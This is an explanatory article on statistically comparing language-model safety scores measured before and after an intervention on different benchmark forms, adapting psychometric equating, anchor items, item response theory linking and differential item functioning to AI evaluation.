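# Comparing safety interventions when the before and after scores come from different test sets

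## How a change of test set can look like a change in safety

Evaluators usually judge whether a change has made a language model safer by testing the model before and after the change and comparing the scores. This works well when both tests use the same prompts and scoring, but often they do not. A benchmark's maintainers may have replaced prompts that leaked into training data, or the first score may come from a public part of the benchmark and the second from a private part. Some of the difference between the scores may then come from the tests rather than the model. Examiners in education faced this problem about a century ago, because they needed several versions of an exam to prevent cheating but still wanted to compare the people who took them.

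### Items, forms and scores

An *item* is a test prompt or task together with its scoring rule. For example, an item might pair the prompt "How do I make a bomb?" with a rule that a refusal passes and a set of instructions fails. A *test form* is a particular set of items that produces a score. Each new version of a benchmark is a form, and so is each *split*, which is a part of the benchmark such as its public or private set. An *intervention* is a change meant to make a model safer: further training, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), or a filter on its inputs or outputs.

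Most safety scores are percentages. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical benchmark, which the industry consortium MLCommons built to cover 12 categories of hazard. The benchmark has a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading, each with 12,000 prompts. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's standard, and the score is the percentage that do. Other benchmarks report the percentage of harmful prompts that a model refuses, so a higher score is better.

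Developers of college admissions tests try to match different forms of a test in content and statistics, but the forms still differ somewhat in difficulty (Kolen, 1988, *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*). AI benchmarks have the same problem. ARC-AGI, a collection of grid puzzles, measures reasoning rather than safety, but its splits are unusually well documented. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version's public evaluation set has generally proved easier than its private one.

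### Two parts of one difference

Suppose a model takes form X before an intervention and form Y after it. The observed difference splits into two parts:

Y(after) − X(before) = [Y(after) − Y(before)] + [Y(before) − X(before)]

The first bracket is the effect of the intervention on a common form, here form Y. The second is the difference between the forms for the original model. The equation always holds, because Y(before) enters once with a plus and once with a minus. The trouble is that nobody has measured Y(before). (Form X could serve as the common form just as well, and then the missing number is the changed model's score on X.)

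Kolen gives a classroom example in which the mean score on a 40-item test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, but the two years used different forms of the test. The second form may have been easier, the second group of students may have been better, or both, and we can't tell which from the two means alone. *Equating* is the statistical adjustment for the difference between forms. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes it as the strongest kind of *linking*, the general name for methods that relate scores on one form to scores on another. After successful equating, scores from the two forms are interchangeable for any purpose.

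To see how large the form difference might be, one needs a model of how items produce scores. The *two-parameter logistic model* comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the chance of passing an item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the *latent score*, the tendency the test is meant to measure, such as refusing harmful requests. The item's *difficulty* b is the latent score at which a language model passes the item half the time. Its *discrimination* a sets how sharply the pass rate rises around that point. Both θ and b are in logits, the units of log odds. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They treated the language models as test-takers, the prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers.

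Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful prompts on form X before safety training and 80% on form Y after it. For simplicity, assume that a = 1 throughout and that all items within a form are equally difficult, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varies roughly tenfold within every benchmark they fitted. A pass rate of 70% means that θ − b = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a pass rate of 80% means that θ − b = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The difference θ − b has grown by 0.54 logits, which could come from a rise in θ or an equal fall in b. If the items on form Y are 0.54 logits easier than those on form X, the original model would also have refused 80% of form Y, and the training has not changed θ.

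Other assumptions about form Y fit the same two scores equally well:

| How much easier form Y is (logits) | Original model's score on Y | Effect of training on Y (points) | Form difference (points) | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.54 (Y is harder) | 58% | +22 | −12 | +1.08 |
| 0 | 70% | +10 | 0 | +0.54 |
| 0.54 | 80% | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 86% | −6 | +16 | −0.46 |

In the last row the training has made the model less safe, although the reported score went up by ten points.

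### Why the responses alone cannot settle it

No analysis of the two sets of responses can show which row is right. If you add any constant c to both the trained model's θ and the difficulty of every item on form Y, each θ − b stays the same, so every item keeps the same chance of a pass and the data are just as probable as before. But the estimated effect of the training changes by c. Statisticians say that the effect is *not identified*, meaning that different values of it fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

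Wallin and Huang's *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the same algebra for two groups of people who answer the same questions, when any question may work differently in each group. For a closely related model, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that with three or more items and large groups, the data determine everything except this sliding constant. One reliable fact about where the two scales meet is then enough to fix the rest. Wallin and Huang show that if discrimination may also differ between the groups, the data determine neither the scale's starting point nor its unit, so one fact is no longer enough.

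The design of the comparison has to supply the missing fact. Kolen gives the example of a mean score of 72 on one 100-item form and 77 on another. If one large, representative group took both forms, with the order balanced so that fatigue and practice cancel out, the second form is five points easier. If two different groups each took one form, these means don't establish whether the forms differ in difficulty. For language models, evaluators can run the original model on form Y as well, run a set of other models on both forms (a *reference panel*), or keep some items on both forms (*anchor items*). If the forms share neither items nor models, the scores can be compared only if someone assigned the items to the forms at random.

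When testing people, an examiner can also hand out two versions of a test alternately across a hall, so that the groups taking them are equal on average. An intervention study has only one model before and one after, so it has to randomise the items instead of the test-takers.

### Random splits and other splits

Assigning items to forms at random makes the expected form difference zero without anyone having to measure it, though the forms will still differ somewhat by chance. The method goes back to the beginnings of the field. Moses recounts how the developers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War, assigned items to forms at random, checked the difficulty of the resulting forms, and treated raw scores on those that passed the check as interchangeable. A modern example is AILuminate, whose practice and official sets are both random draws from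 one pool of prompts. For a system with 2% violating responses, the difference in scores between two random sets of 12,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Chance differences are larger on small forms. For a model that passes 70% of items, the difference in scores between two random forms of 200 items each has a standard error of 4.6 points, even if the model hasn't changed.

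Many splits are not random. A split by date puts newer prompts on the later form, which may reflect newer attack methods. A split by attack type changes what the model has to resist, so the size of the difference between forms may depend on the model. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which techniques that worked against one AI system were often less effective against others. A split by difficulty deliberately makes the forms unequal. For instance, the puzzles that most human testers solved easily went into the public training set of ARC-AGI-2.

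Experiments that score one system on two test sets show how much the choice of test set matters. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) studies models that divide words into their meaningful parts, in 19 languages. When the researchers held out test data at random, the scores of four types of model matched their scores on fresh random samples; a small transformer model, for example, got 0.68 on both. When they chose the held-out data to be as unlike the training data as possible, the same type of model got 0.59 on it and 0.67 on a fresh sample. If the 0.59 had been measured before an intervention and the 0.67 after it, the model would seem to have improved by 0.08, entirely because the test data changed.

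Careful construction can make test sets closer in difficulty even without random assignment. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues grouped tasks so that mean human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets differed by at most one percentage point. But puzzles that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a language model. By contrast, the public set of its successor, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), deliberately leaves out some of what the private set contains, to make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, scores drop by 10–20% from public to private sets, and only 13 of 66 papers report both. Some of that drop may come from systems having been trained on the public tasks rather than from a difference in difficulty. Whatever its cause, the drop would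 distort a comparison of an earlier public score with a later private one.

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found, across a range of language tasks, that random splits consistently overestimate how well a system will do on new data. It recommends collecting more diverse data or, failing that, splitting adversarially. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator needs two similar test forms to tell whether training helped, but a form unlike the old one to tell how well a model will withstand next year's attacks.

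### How much of ten points is luck

When the items on both forms are random draws from the same pool, ordinary statistics can say how far to trust the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The standard error of a pass rate p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 200 items comes to 3.2 points at 70% and 2.8 points at 80%. If the two scores come from separate random items, the standard error of the difference is

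√(3.2² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.3 points

and the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gain runs from about 1.6 to 18.4.

If the model answers the same 200 items both times, the evaluator can compare the responses item by item. This *paired* comparison is more precise, because a prompt that was hard before the training tends to be hard after it, and that shared difficulty cancels. Miller's formula subtracts a term for the correlation r between the two sets of item scores:

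√(3.2² + 2.8² − 2r × 3.2 × 2.8)

With r = 0.6, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points and the interval narrows to 4.6–15.4. To reach the same precision with separate items, the evaluator would need about 490 in each test set instead of 200.

Both figures assume that the items are independent, which is optimistic. Prompt writers often produce several variants of one idea (the suppliers for AILuminate were allowed to), and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that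 only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

None of these intervals accounts for the difference between the forms when the split is not random. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't remove that difference. With 20,000 items on each form, the interval around the ten-point gain would shrink to less than a point on either side, but all ten points could still come from form Y being easier.

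### Spurious effects from graders and from changed meaning

A *spurious effect* is a score change that people credit to an intervention but that comes from something in the measurement. It has three causes: different items, a different grader, and items that change meaning after the intervention. The last two can happen even when the prompts stay the same.

A grader here is whatever decides whether a response passes, be it a person, a list of phrases to match or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what its errors do to a score. In terms of refusals, if the model truly refuses a share p of prompts, the expected score is

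(share of refusals that the grader passes) × p + (share of harmful answers that the grader passes) × (1 − p)

If training does nothing to the model in the earlier example, which refuses 70% of prompts, a perfect grader still gives it 70%. A second grader that recognises every refusal but also passes one harmful answer in three gives it 0.70 + 0.30/3 = 80%. Scores can also differ misleadingly when the grader is equally accurate both times. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of the responses from each correctly. The expected measured success rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60, because the grader misses more successes than it falsely counts for the first system and does the reverse for the second.

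Switching benchmarks usually means switching graders too. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed each came with a prescribed grader, ranging from simple text matching to a fine-tuned language model. Keeping the same grader does not fully solve the problem, because an intervention can change the style of a model's answers, which can change the grader's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a Claude model that had a distinctive way of responding safely. Two graders often marked these safe responses as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

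The scoring rule also includes how many tries each prompt gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. For the 89% figure, a prompt counted as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on a single response per prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with the methods.

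The remaining cause is a change in how the items relate to the latent score. Suppose the training teaches a model to refuse any prompt that contains a word from a certain list. Items with those words become easier to pass, but the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests phrased in other words does not change. In the logistic model, b falls for those items while θ stays the same. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*, which means that two groups with the same latent score, here the model before and after training, pass an item at different rates. AILuminate's rules forbid a similar practice, in which developers analyse the topics in the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse questions about them selectively. Rerunning the original prompts with the original grader does not guard against differential item functioning.

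## Theory: linking two test sets through shared items or shared models

The running example is missing the original model's score on form Y. A language model stays the same until someone changes it, so an evaluator who still has the original model can run it on form Y and calculate the form difference. A school examiner couldn't do this with last year's pupils, because they have learned more since they took the test. If the evaluator can't run the original model, they have to use a reference panel or anchor items.

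### Who takes which form

In a *single-group design*, the same test-takers take both forms of a test. This is the most direct way to compare their difficulty, but testing programmes rarely use it on people. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, point out that administrators of the SAT, an American college admissions test, would have to persuade candidates to sit two full tests, probably on the same day. People also get tired or improve with practice. A model that starts every prompt with an empty context doesn't tire or improve, so the evaluator only has to keep the system prompt, sampling settings, number of tries and grader the same.

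Outsiders can't rerun the original model if it ran only on its developer's servers and the developer has retired it, though anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights. Private forms can also be an obstacle, because running one on a hosted model requires the maintainers to send their prompts to the host, and they may refuse for fear of a leak. If form X has already leaked into the trained model's training data, running the trained model on form X is no use, but evaluators can still run the original model on form Y. A rerun may also cost too much, for instance when the items are long agent tasks or when people grade the responses, and a partial rerun helps in such cases. If the original model passes about 76% of 200 items drawn at random from a form of 12,000, the standard error of its score is 3 points.

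If the original model is gone but similar models survive, the evaluator can run those on both forms as a reference panel. Suppose that eight such models score 6 points higher on form Y than on form X on average, and that the standard deviation of their differences is 3 points. The best guess is then that the original model would have scored 76% on form Y, which leaves 4 of the 10 points for the training. But the original model may depart from the average as the others do, so the standard error of this guess is

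3 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 3.2 points

and the 95% interval for the effect of the training runs from −3.5 to 11.5 points. A panel of 80 models would narrow it only to about −2 to 10. Most of the uncertainty is about how one particular model differs from the average, and more panel models don't reduce that.

In a *randomly equivalent groups* design, the forms are handed out at random, as in the exam hall. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, uses this design within each round, according to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023). Kolen notes that it needs larger samples than a single-group design. It is usually a poor choice for language models. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the average scores of two random groups of 20 models has a standard error of 4.7 points from chance alone. Running the same 20 models on both forms reduces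 the standard error of the average form difference to 0.7 points, given the 3-point standard deviation above.

Large testing programmes often can't use either design, because they want every candidate to see a new form. Instead, they give different forms to different groups and include some shared items, called anchors, on both forms. Psychometricians call this the *non-equivalent groups with anchor test* design. Kolen adds anchors to the example of two groups that average 72 and 77 on different 100-item forms. The forms now share 20 items, and the first group answers 65% of them correctly and the second 75%. The second group is ten points better on the shared items but only five points better on the full form, which suggests that the second form is five points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is greatly simplified and that a proper equating might reverse the conclusion.

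### Forty anchor items in the running example

Suppose that forms X and Y have 200 items each and share 40 of them. The model passes 28 of the 40 before the training and 30 after it. The anchors are the same items both times, so an easier form can't explain this gain. In logits it is

ln(30/10) − ln(28/12) = 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25

The gain on the full forms was 0.54 logits. About half of it, 0.25, is therefore due to the change in the model, and the other 0.29 is due to form Y being easier. On this estimate, the original model would have refused about 76% of the items on form Y, so the training added about 4 percentage points rather than 10.

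But 40 items are too few to settle the matter. The anchor gain is 5 points, and if the responses before and after correlate at 0.6, its standard error is

√(7.2² + 6.8² − 2 × 0.6 × 7.2 × 6.8) ≈ 6.3 points

A correlation of about 0.6 arises, for example, if the model passes 26 anchors both times, 2 only before the training and 4 only after it. The whole link then rests on six items that changed, and six tosses of a fair coin come out at least as unevenly as four to two 69% of the time. The 95% interval for the anchor gain runs from −7 to 17 points, or from −0.37 to 0.87 logits. The original model might have refused anything from 63% to 85% of form Y. So the anchors are compatible with training that did nothing, with training that produced the whole ten points, and with training that did some harm. (The logits are approximate, since they treat the anchors as equally difficult, and the correlation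 suggests that they aren't.)

The other 160 items on each form don't help. The estimated form difference is the total gain minus the anchor gain, and the estimated effect of the training is the total gain minus the form difference:

0.54 − (0.54 − 0.25) = 0.25

The total gain cancels, leaving only the anchor gain and its error. The remaining items would be informative if a reference panel had taken them, because the evaluator would then know something about their difficulty.

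Most psychometricians would accept 40 anchors out of 200. Moses gives the traditional recommendation as at least 20 items or 20% of the test, and some programmes use far more. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* reports that the mathematics tests of TIMSS, an international school survey, had 126 items in common in 2007 and 2011. But the 20% rule assumes many test-takers. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 people per item for one common kind of equating, so each group's average performance on the anchors was known quite precisely. With one model before and one after, the sample size is the number of anchors. The evaluator would need about 245 anchors to distinguish a five-point gain from zero at the 95% level, which is more than the total number of items in form Y.

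The choice of anchors matters as well as the number. Kolen describes two groups that both average 75% on a test split evenly between type I and type II items. Group A passes 70% of type I and 80% of type II, and group B does the reverse. If three-quarters of the anchors are type I, group A passes 72.5% of them and group B 77.5%, so B looks better although the groups are equal on the full test. Safety training could have the same effect if it made a model refuse more requests for malware and fewer for self-harm advice. If the anchors were mostly about malware, they would show a five-point gain, as large as the one above, with no overall change. Kolen therefore recommends that anchors be a miniature version of the whole test in content and statistical properties. They must also keep their meaning after the intervention, which is a separate condition and harder to meet.

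### Converting scores from one form to the other

So far the aim has been to find one missing score. A benchmark's maintainers may want more, namely a table that converts any score on the new version to the old one. Let μ and σ stand for the mean and standard deviation of a reference panel's scores on each form. *Mean equating* shifts every score by the same amount:

x = y − (μ_Y − μ_X)

In Kolen's single-group example the means are 72 and 77, so a score of 70 on the second form corresponds to 65 on the first. The weakness of the method is that a constant difference in difficulty rarely produces a constant difference in scores. If every item on form Y is one logit easier than every item on form X, and a = 1 throughout, the logistic model gives these scores:

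| Score on form X | Score of the same model on form Y | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 70% | 86% | 16 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

A mean adjustment based on a panel of mediocre models would badly overcorrect the score of a very safe one.

*Linear equating* also matches the spread of the scores:

x = μ_X + (σ_X/σ_Y)(y − μ_Y)

If the standard deviations are 9 on the first form and 10 on the second, the conversion in Kolen's example becomes x = 0.9y + 2.7. A score of 67 on the second form now converts to 63 and a score of 87 to 81, so the adjustment grows from four points to six.

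*Equipercentile equating* allows the relation to be any rising curve. For each score on form Y, the analyst finds the percentage of test-takers who score below it, counting half of those who score exactly that, and then looks up the score on form X with the same percentile rank. If F_X and F_Y are the functions that turn scores into percentile ranks, the conversion is

x = F_X⁻¹(F_Y(y))

Kolen illustrates the method with two 40-item forms of the mathematics section of the ACT, another American admissions test, which more than 3,000 people took. A score of 20 on the second form has a percentile rank just below 50, as does a score of about 17 on the first. A score of 25 on the second form corresponds to about 23 on the first. The method needs plenty of data, since each model in a panel of 20 accounts for five percentile ranks. Moses describes smoothing the distributions before equating, or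 the conversion curve afterwards, to reduce random error, though this adds some bias. Smoothing doesn't provide data for parts of the scale where the panel has no models.

When different groups took the two forms, the conversion has to go through the anchor. In *chained equating*, the analyst uses the group that took form Y to convert scores on Y into scores on the anchor set A, and then uses the group that took form X to convert anchor scores into scores on X. Written as functions, this is

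x = g(h(y))

where h is the linear or equipercentile conversion from Y to A, and g is the conversion from A to X. The method assumes that each conversion would have come out the same in the other group, which nobody can check with these data.

The alternative is to estimate how each group would have done on the form it didn't take. The *Tucker method* does this by regression. It assumes, among other things, that a given anchor score predicts the same average form score in both groups. Kolen applies it to the groups that averaged 72 and 77 and supposes that it puts the second group four points ahead on either form. The first group would then have averaged 73 on the second form, and the second group 76 on the first. Averaging the two groups gives 74 for the first form and 75 for the second, so the second form is one point *easier*, whereas the simple calculation made it five points harder.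 The methods disagree because regression treats a short anchor as a noisy measure and carries only part of the ten-point anchor gap over to the full form. (Moses reports that chained methods tend to be less biased when the groups differ substantially.)

An evaluator with one model before and one after has no distribution of scores on either form, so they can't use the linear or equipercentile methods without a panel. The only method left is the shift, which the anchor calculation in the running example applies in logits.

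### Linking latent scores

Item response theory links the items' parameters instead of the total scores. If all items have been fitted on one scale, a model gets the same θ from either form, apart from measurement error. Getting the items onto one scale is difficult because the fitting software needs a zero point and a unit, and it often sets the test-takers' mean θ to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If one panel takes form X, a newer, generally safer panel takes form Y, and the two forms are fitted separately, a model that hasn't changed will get a lower θ on form Y.

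The two scales differ by a straight-line conversion:

θ* = Aθ + B,  b* = Ab + B,  a* = a/A

Substituting these into the logistic model shows that they leave every pass rate alone:

a*(θ* − b*) = (a/A)(Aθ + B − Ab − B) = a(θ − b)

The anchors determine A and B, because an unchanged anchor item should have the same difficulty and discrimination on both scales after conversion.

The *mean/sigma* method chooses A and B so that the anchors' difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation in both fits. In an example from Cook and Eignor, 20 anchors have a mean difficulty of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first fit, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the second. To move the second fit onto the first scale,

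A = 1.06/0.97 = 1.09
B = 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43 = 0.29

If the model assumes that all items discriminate equally, A is 1 and B is the difference in means, 0.33. Battauz (2015) describes *equateIRT*, a software package for these calculations. It includes the *mean/mean* method, which divides the anchors' average discrimination in the second fit by their average in the first to get A, then finds B as before.

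The *Stocking–Lord* method compares whole curves. At any θ, adding up the anchors' chances of a pass gives the expected number of anchors passed. The method looks for the A and B that bring the two fits' totals as close together as possible, by minimising

∫ [Σ P₁(θ) − Σ P₂*(θ)]² h(θ) dθ

Here P₁ is an anchor's curve in the first fit, P₂* is its curve from the second fit after conversion, the sums run over the anchors, and h(θ) is the weight on each part of the scale. Because the formula sums over anchors before squaring, an anchor that has become easier can offset one that has become harder. The *Haebara* method squares each anchor's gap before summing, so they can't cancel.

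Two other approaches don't need A and B. *Joint calibration* puts everything on one scale by fitting all the responses to both forms in one model, with a single set of parameters for each anchor. *Fixed item parameters* holds the anchors at their old values and estimates only the new items and test-takers. Moses describes a similar design for a growing pool of items, in which each new form contains some items from the pool, and these put the new ones on the pool's scale. This design would suit a benchmark that replaces some of its prompts every year. But Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, point out that carrying old item estimates forward assumes that every item has stayed the same, whereas a conversion fitted to all the anchors together needs them to stay the same only in aggregate.

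All of these methods need enough test-takers to estimate the items' parameters. The SAT used 2,500 to 3,000 people per item to fit a three-parameter model, which includes the chance of guessing correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the simpler two-parameter model with at most 192 language models, so the parameters of safety items, and any links between test sets that rely on them, are likely to be much less precise.

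People who read safety reports want percentages rather than logits. Once the items are on one scale, the expected score on a form is the sum of its items' chances of a pass at a given θ, and two scores correspond if they come from the same θ. In the running example, the trained model's 80% on form Y corresponds to 75% on form X. The training's gain of 0.25 logits is therefore 5 points on form X but about 4 on form Y, because expected scores rise with θ at different rates on the two forms. Strictly, this conversion applies only to expected scores, not to the scores test-takers actually get. Cook and Eignor say that testing programmes use it for actual scores anyway, with reasonable results but no theoretical justification.

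### When a link counts as equating

A conversion table always produces numbers, even if they are meaningless. Moses lists six requirements a link must meet to count as equating, but accepts that real tests rarely meet them perfectly.

Both forms must measure the same construct under the same conditions. Kolen states that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not content. If form X contains plain requests for dangerous chemistry and form Y contains the same requests hidden in role-play, the forms may measure different tendencies. The OECD faces a milder version of this problem whenever it revises what PISA tests. Changes in mathematics scores between 2018 and 2022, for example, partly reflect how students do on the aspects that the new test emphasises. Changing the grader or the number of tries per prompt is enough to violate the requirement for the same conditions.

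The forms must also be equally and highly reliable, and the link must satisfy *equity*, meaning that it makes no difference to any test-taker which form they get. Forms that differ in reliability fail this requirement. Suppose a developer may release any model that refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts, and a certain model's true rate is 88%. It will pass by luck about 22% of the time on a form of 200 items but only about 3% of the time on a form of 1,000. The developer would therefore prefer the short form even if both had the same average difficulty, and equating would not change that. The psychometrician Frederic Lord, whom Cook and Eignor quote, drew what he called an awkward conclusion from equity. Forms of different difficulty can't be equally reliable for everyone, so strictly speaking nobody can equate the scores people actually obtain on them. Equating is then possible only between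 forms of equal difficulty, which don't need it. Testing programmes still equate forms that differ in difficulty, and this works acceptably when the forms are close.

*Symmetry* means that converting a score from form X to form Y and back returns the original score. Regression is not symmetric. If scores on the two forms have the same spread and correlate at 0.8, regression predicts that a model 20 points above the panel's average on form X will score 16 points above average on form Y. Predicting back from that score gives only 12.8 points above average on form X.

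*Population invariance* requires the link to be the same whichever test-takers supply the data. In Moses's example, the tables that convert ACT scores to SAT scores differ for men and women, mainly because mathematics makes up a quarter of the ACT score in question and half of the SAT score. This is probably the most troublesome requirement for language models, because a panel is a handful of models that happened to be available. The panel should resemble the *original* model, because its score is the missing one. Suppose that the four panel models most like it score 9 points higher on form Y, and the other four score 3 points higher. The average difference is still 6, but 9 is the better estimate for the original model, and using it reduces the estimated effect of the training from four points to one. Evaluators can check for this problem by computing the link separately for different kinds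 of model.

When the requirements aren't met, weaker kinds of linking can still be useful, though they don't make scores interchangeable. A *concordance*, such as the one between the ACT and the SAT, matches scores on two similar but distinct tests for a particular group. Most tables that convert one safety benchmark's scores into another's would be more accurately called concordances. *Vertical scaling* puts tests of increasing difficulty on one scale, as schools do to follow pupils from grade to grade.

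The least demanding kind is *prediction*, and for a before-and-after comparison it may be all the evaluator needs. The question is what one model would have scored on form Y, and for that the conversion doesn't have to be symmetric or work for everybody. It needs a panel that took both forms and resembles the original model. If ρ is the correlation between the panel's scores on the two forms, the standard regression formula is

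predicted y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

and the typical error of the prediction is σ_Y√(1 − ρ²). Moses cites a rule that two tests should correlate at 0.866 or more before anyone publishes a concordance, because at that point knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Half may not be enough. If the panel's scores on form Y have a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction is still off by 5 points in a typical case, and a ten-point gain would only just stand out from the error.

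### Carrying the linking error into the result

*Linking error* is the uncertainty in the link itself. Leaving it out makes a result look more certain than it is, and PISA shows the usual way of putting it in. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives the standard error of a change in a country's mean as

√(SE_before² + SE_after² + link error²)

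For reading, the link error between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points on the PISA scale. If a country's mean has a standard error of 3 points in each year, the standard error of the change is 4.2 points without the link error and 5.8 with it. Testing more students reduces the standard errors of the two means but not the link error. Across the subjects and years that the OECD compared with 2018, link errors ranged from 1.51 to 7.77 points.

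The OECD estimated these errors by rescaling old results with the new methods and measuring how much the shifts varied between countries. For language models, the standard deviation of the shifts across the reference panel serves a similar purpose.

Adding squares is right only if the errors are independent, and in an evaluation they often aren't. If form Y contains some easy items, the trained model's score and the panel's scores both go up. The subtraction then cancels much of the error, and adding the squares would count it twice. Errors can also reinforce each other, and then the formula gives too narrow an interval. Jewsbury and colleagues, who work on the Duolingo English Test, instead use a statistical model that produces many plausible sets of item parameters, called *posterior draws*, and compute a separate A and B for each draw. The spread of the final results then includes the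 linking error and its dependence on the other errors. In a trial with four quarterly batches of data, item difficulties linked this way correlated at 0.998 with those from a single joint calibration.

An evaluator with a spreadsheet of item scores can do something similar by *bootstrapping*. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeping all models' responses to each item together, and also draws the panel models with replacement. The evaluator then recomputes the link and the effect of the training. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the effects shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of items and panel. The evaluator still has to allow for the original model's departure from the panel average, which was the larger part of the error in the earlier example.

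Some comparisons don't need the link. The OECD leaves link error out of the standard errors for gaps within a country, such as the gap between boys and girls, because a shift in the scale moves both groups equally. Likewise, if a developer tests two interventions on copies of one model, and both comparisons go from form X to form Y, subtracting one gain from the other cancels the difference between the forms. The developer learns which intervention worked better, but not whether either worked. One of the "interventions" can be to do nothing, which amounts to rerunning the original model on form Y.

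With a series of benchmark versions, linking errors pile up. If version 1 links to version 2 by A₁₂ and B₁₂, and version 2 to version 3 by A₂₃ and B₂₃, the link from 1 to 3 is

A₁₃ = A₁₂A₂₃,  B₁₃ = A₂₃B₁₂ + B₂₃

and it inherits the errors of both steps. Five links in a row, each with an independent error of 3 points, add up to an error of 6.7. To limit this, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones between 1994 and 2016, which also made it easier to spot a bad link. Battauz's software can average the conversions that come from different routes between the same two forms.

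### Forms that are too easy

Linking works poorly when a model passes nearly every item. On the logit scale, the standard error of a score from n equally difficult items is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. With 200 items, the standard error is 0.18 logits at an 80% pass rate and 0.71 at 99%. At 100% there is no finite estimate, because any sufficiently high θ is consistent with a perfect score.

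This matters because maintainers often replace a benchmark when models have saturated it. Suppose the original model refuses 198 of the 200 prompts on form X, and the new form Y is known to be exactly 3 logits harder. The 95% interval for the model's true refusal rate is 96.4% to 99.9% on form X, but that corresponds to 57% to 98% on form Y. If the trained model then scores 80% on form Y, nobody can tell whether the training helped or harmed, even with no linking error. Anchors from the old form have the same problem, because a model that passed all 40 both before and after training may have become much safer or slightly less safe.

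A different equating method won't fix this. Cook and Eignor note that traditional methods give reasonable results only for scores that some test-taker obtained. At the ceiling, many different models share one score. Item response theory gives a conversion there, but that conversion depends on the logistic curve having the right shape where almost no responses test it. The evaluator needs items that the original model sometimes fails, so they need to run that model on form Y or on harder anchors before it is retired.

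## Theory: testing whether items keep their meaning after an intervention

Linking scores through anchor items assumes that the anchors work the same way before and after the intervention. This assumption is reasonable for a school exam with secret questions, but harder to justify for safety training, because the developer is deliberately changing how the model answers prompts like the anchors. Testing programmes check their items for differential item functioning (DIF), usually between groups such as boys and girls. An evaluator can run the same checks with "before" and "after" as the groups.

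### Two ways for an item to change

Training can change an item's discrimination a, its difficulty b or both. Write a′ and b′ for their values after the training. For a model whose latent score θ stays the same, the log odds of passing the item change by

a′(θ − b′) − a(θ − b)

If only the difficulty changes, this equals a(b − b′), which is the same at every θ. Psychometricians call this case *uniform DIF*. Suppose a = 1 and the item becomes one logit easier. A model that passed it 50% of the time now passes it 73% of the time, and a safer model goes from 88% to 95%.

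If an item's discrimination changes, the size of the effect depends on θ, which is called *non-uniform DIF*. Briggs and Claude Code's *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a course text that an AI tool helped to write, plots an item with a difficulty of 0 in both groups but a discrimination of 1.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. If training lowered the discrimination from 1.5 to 0.6, the pass rate would rise from 5% to 23% at θ = −2 and fall from 95% to 77% at θ = 2. Unsafe models would pass the item more often and safe ones less often, so it would separate the two less well than before.

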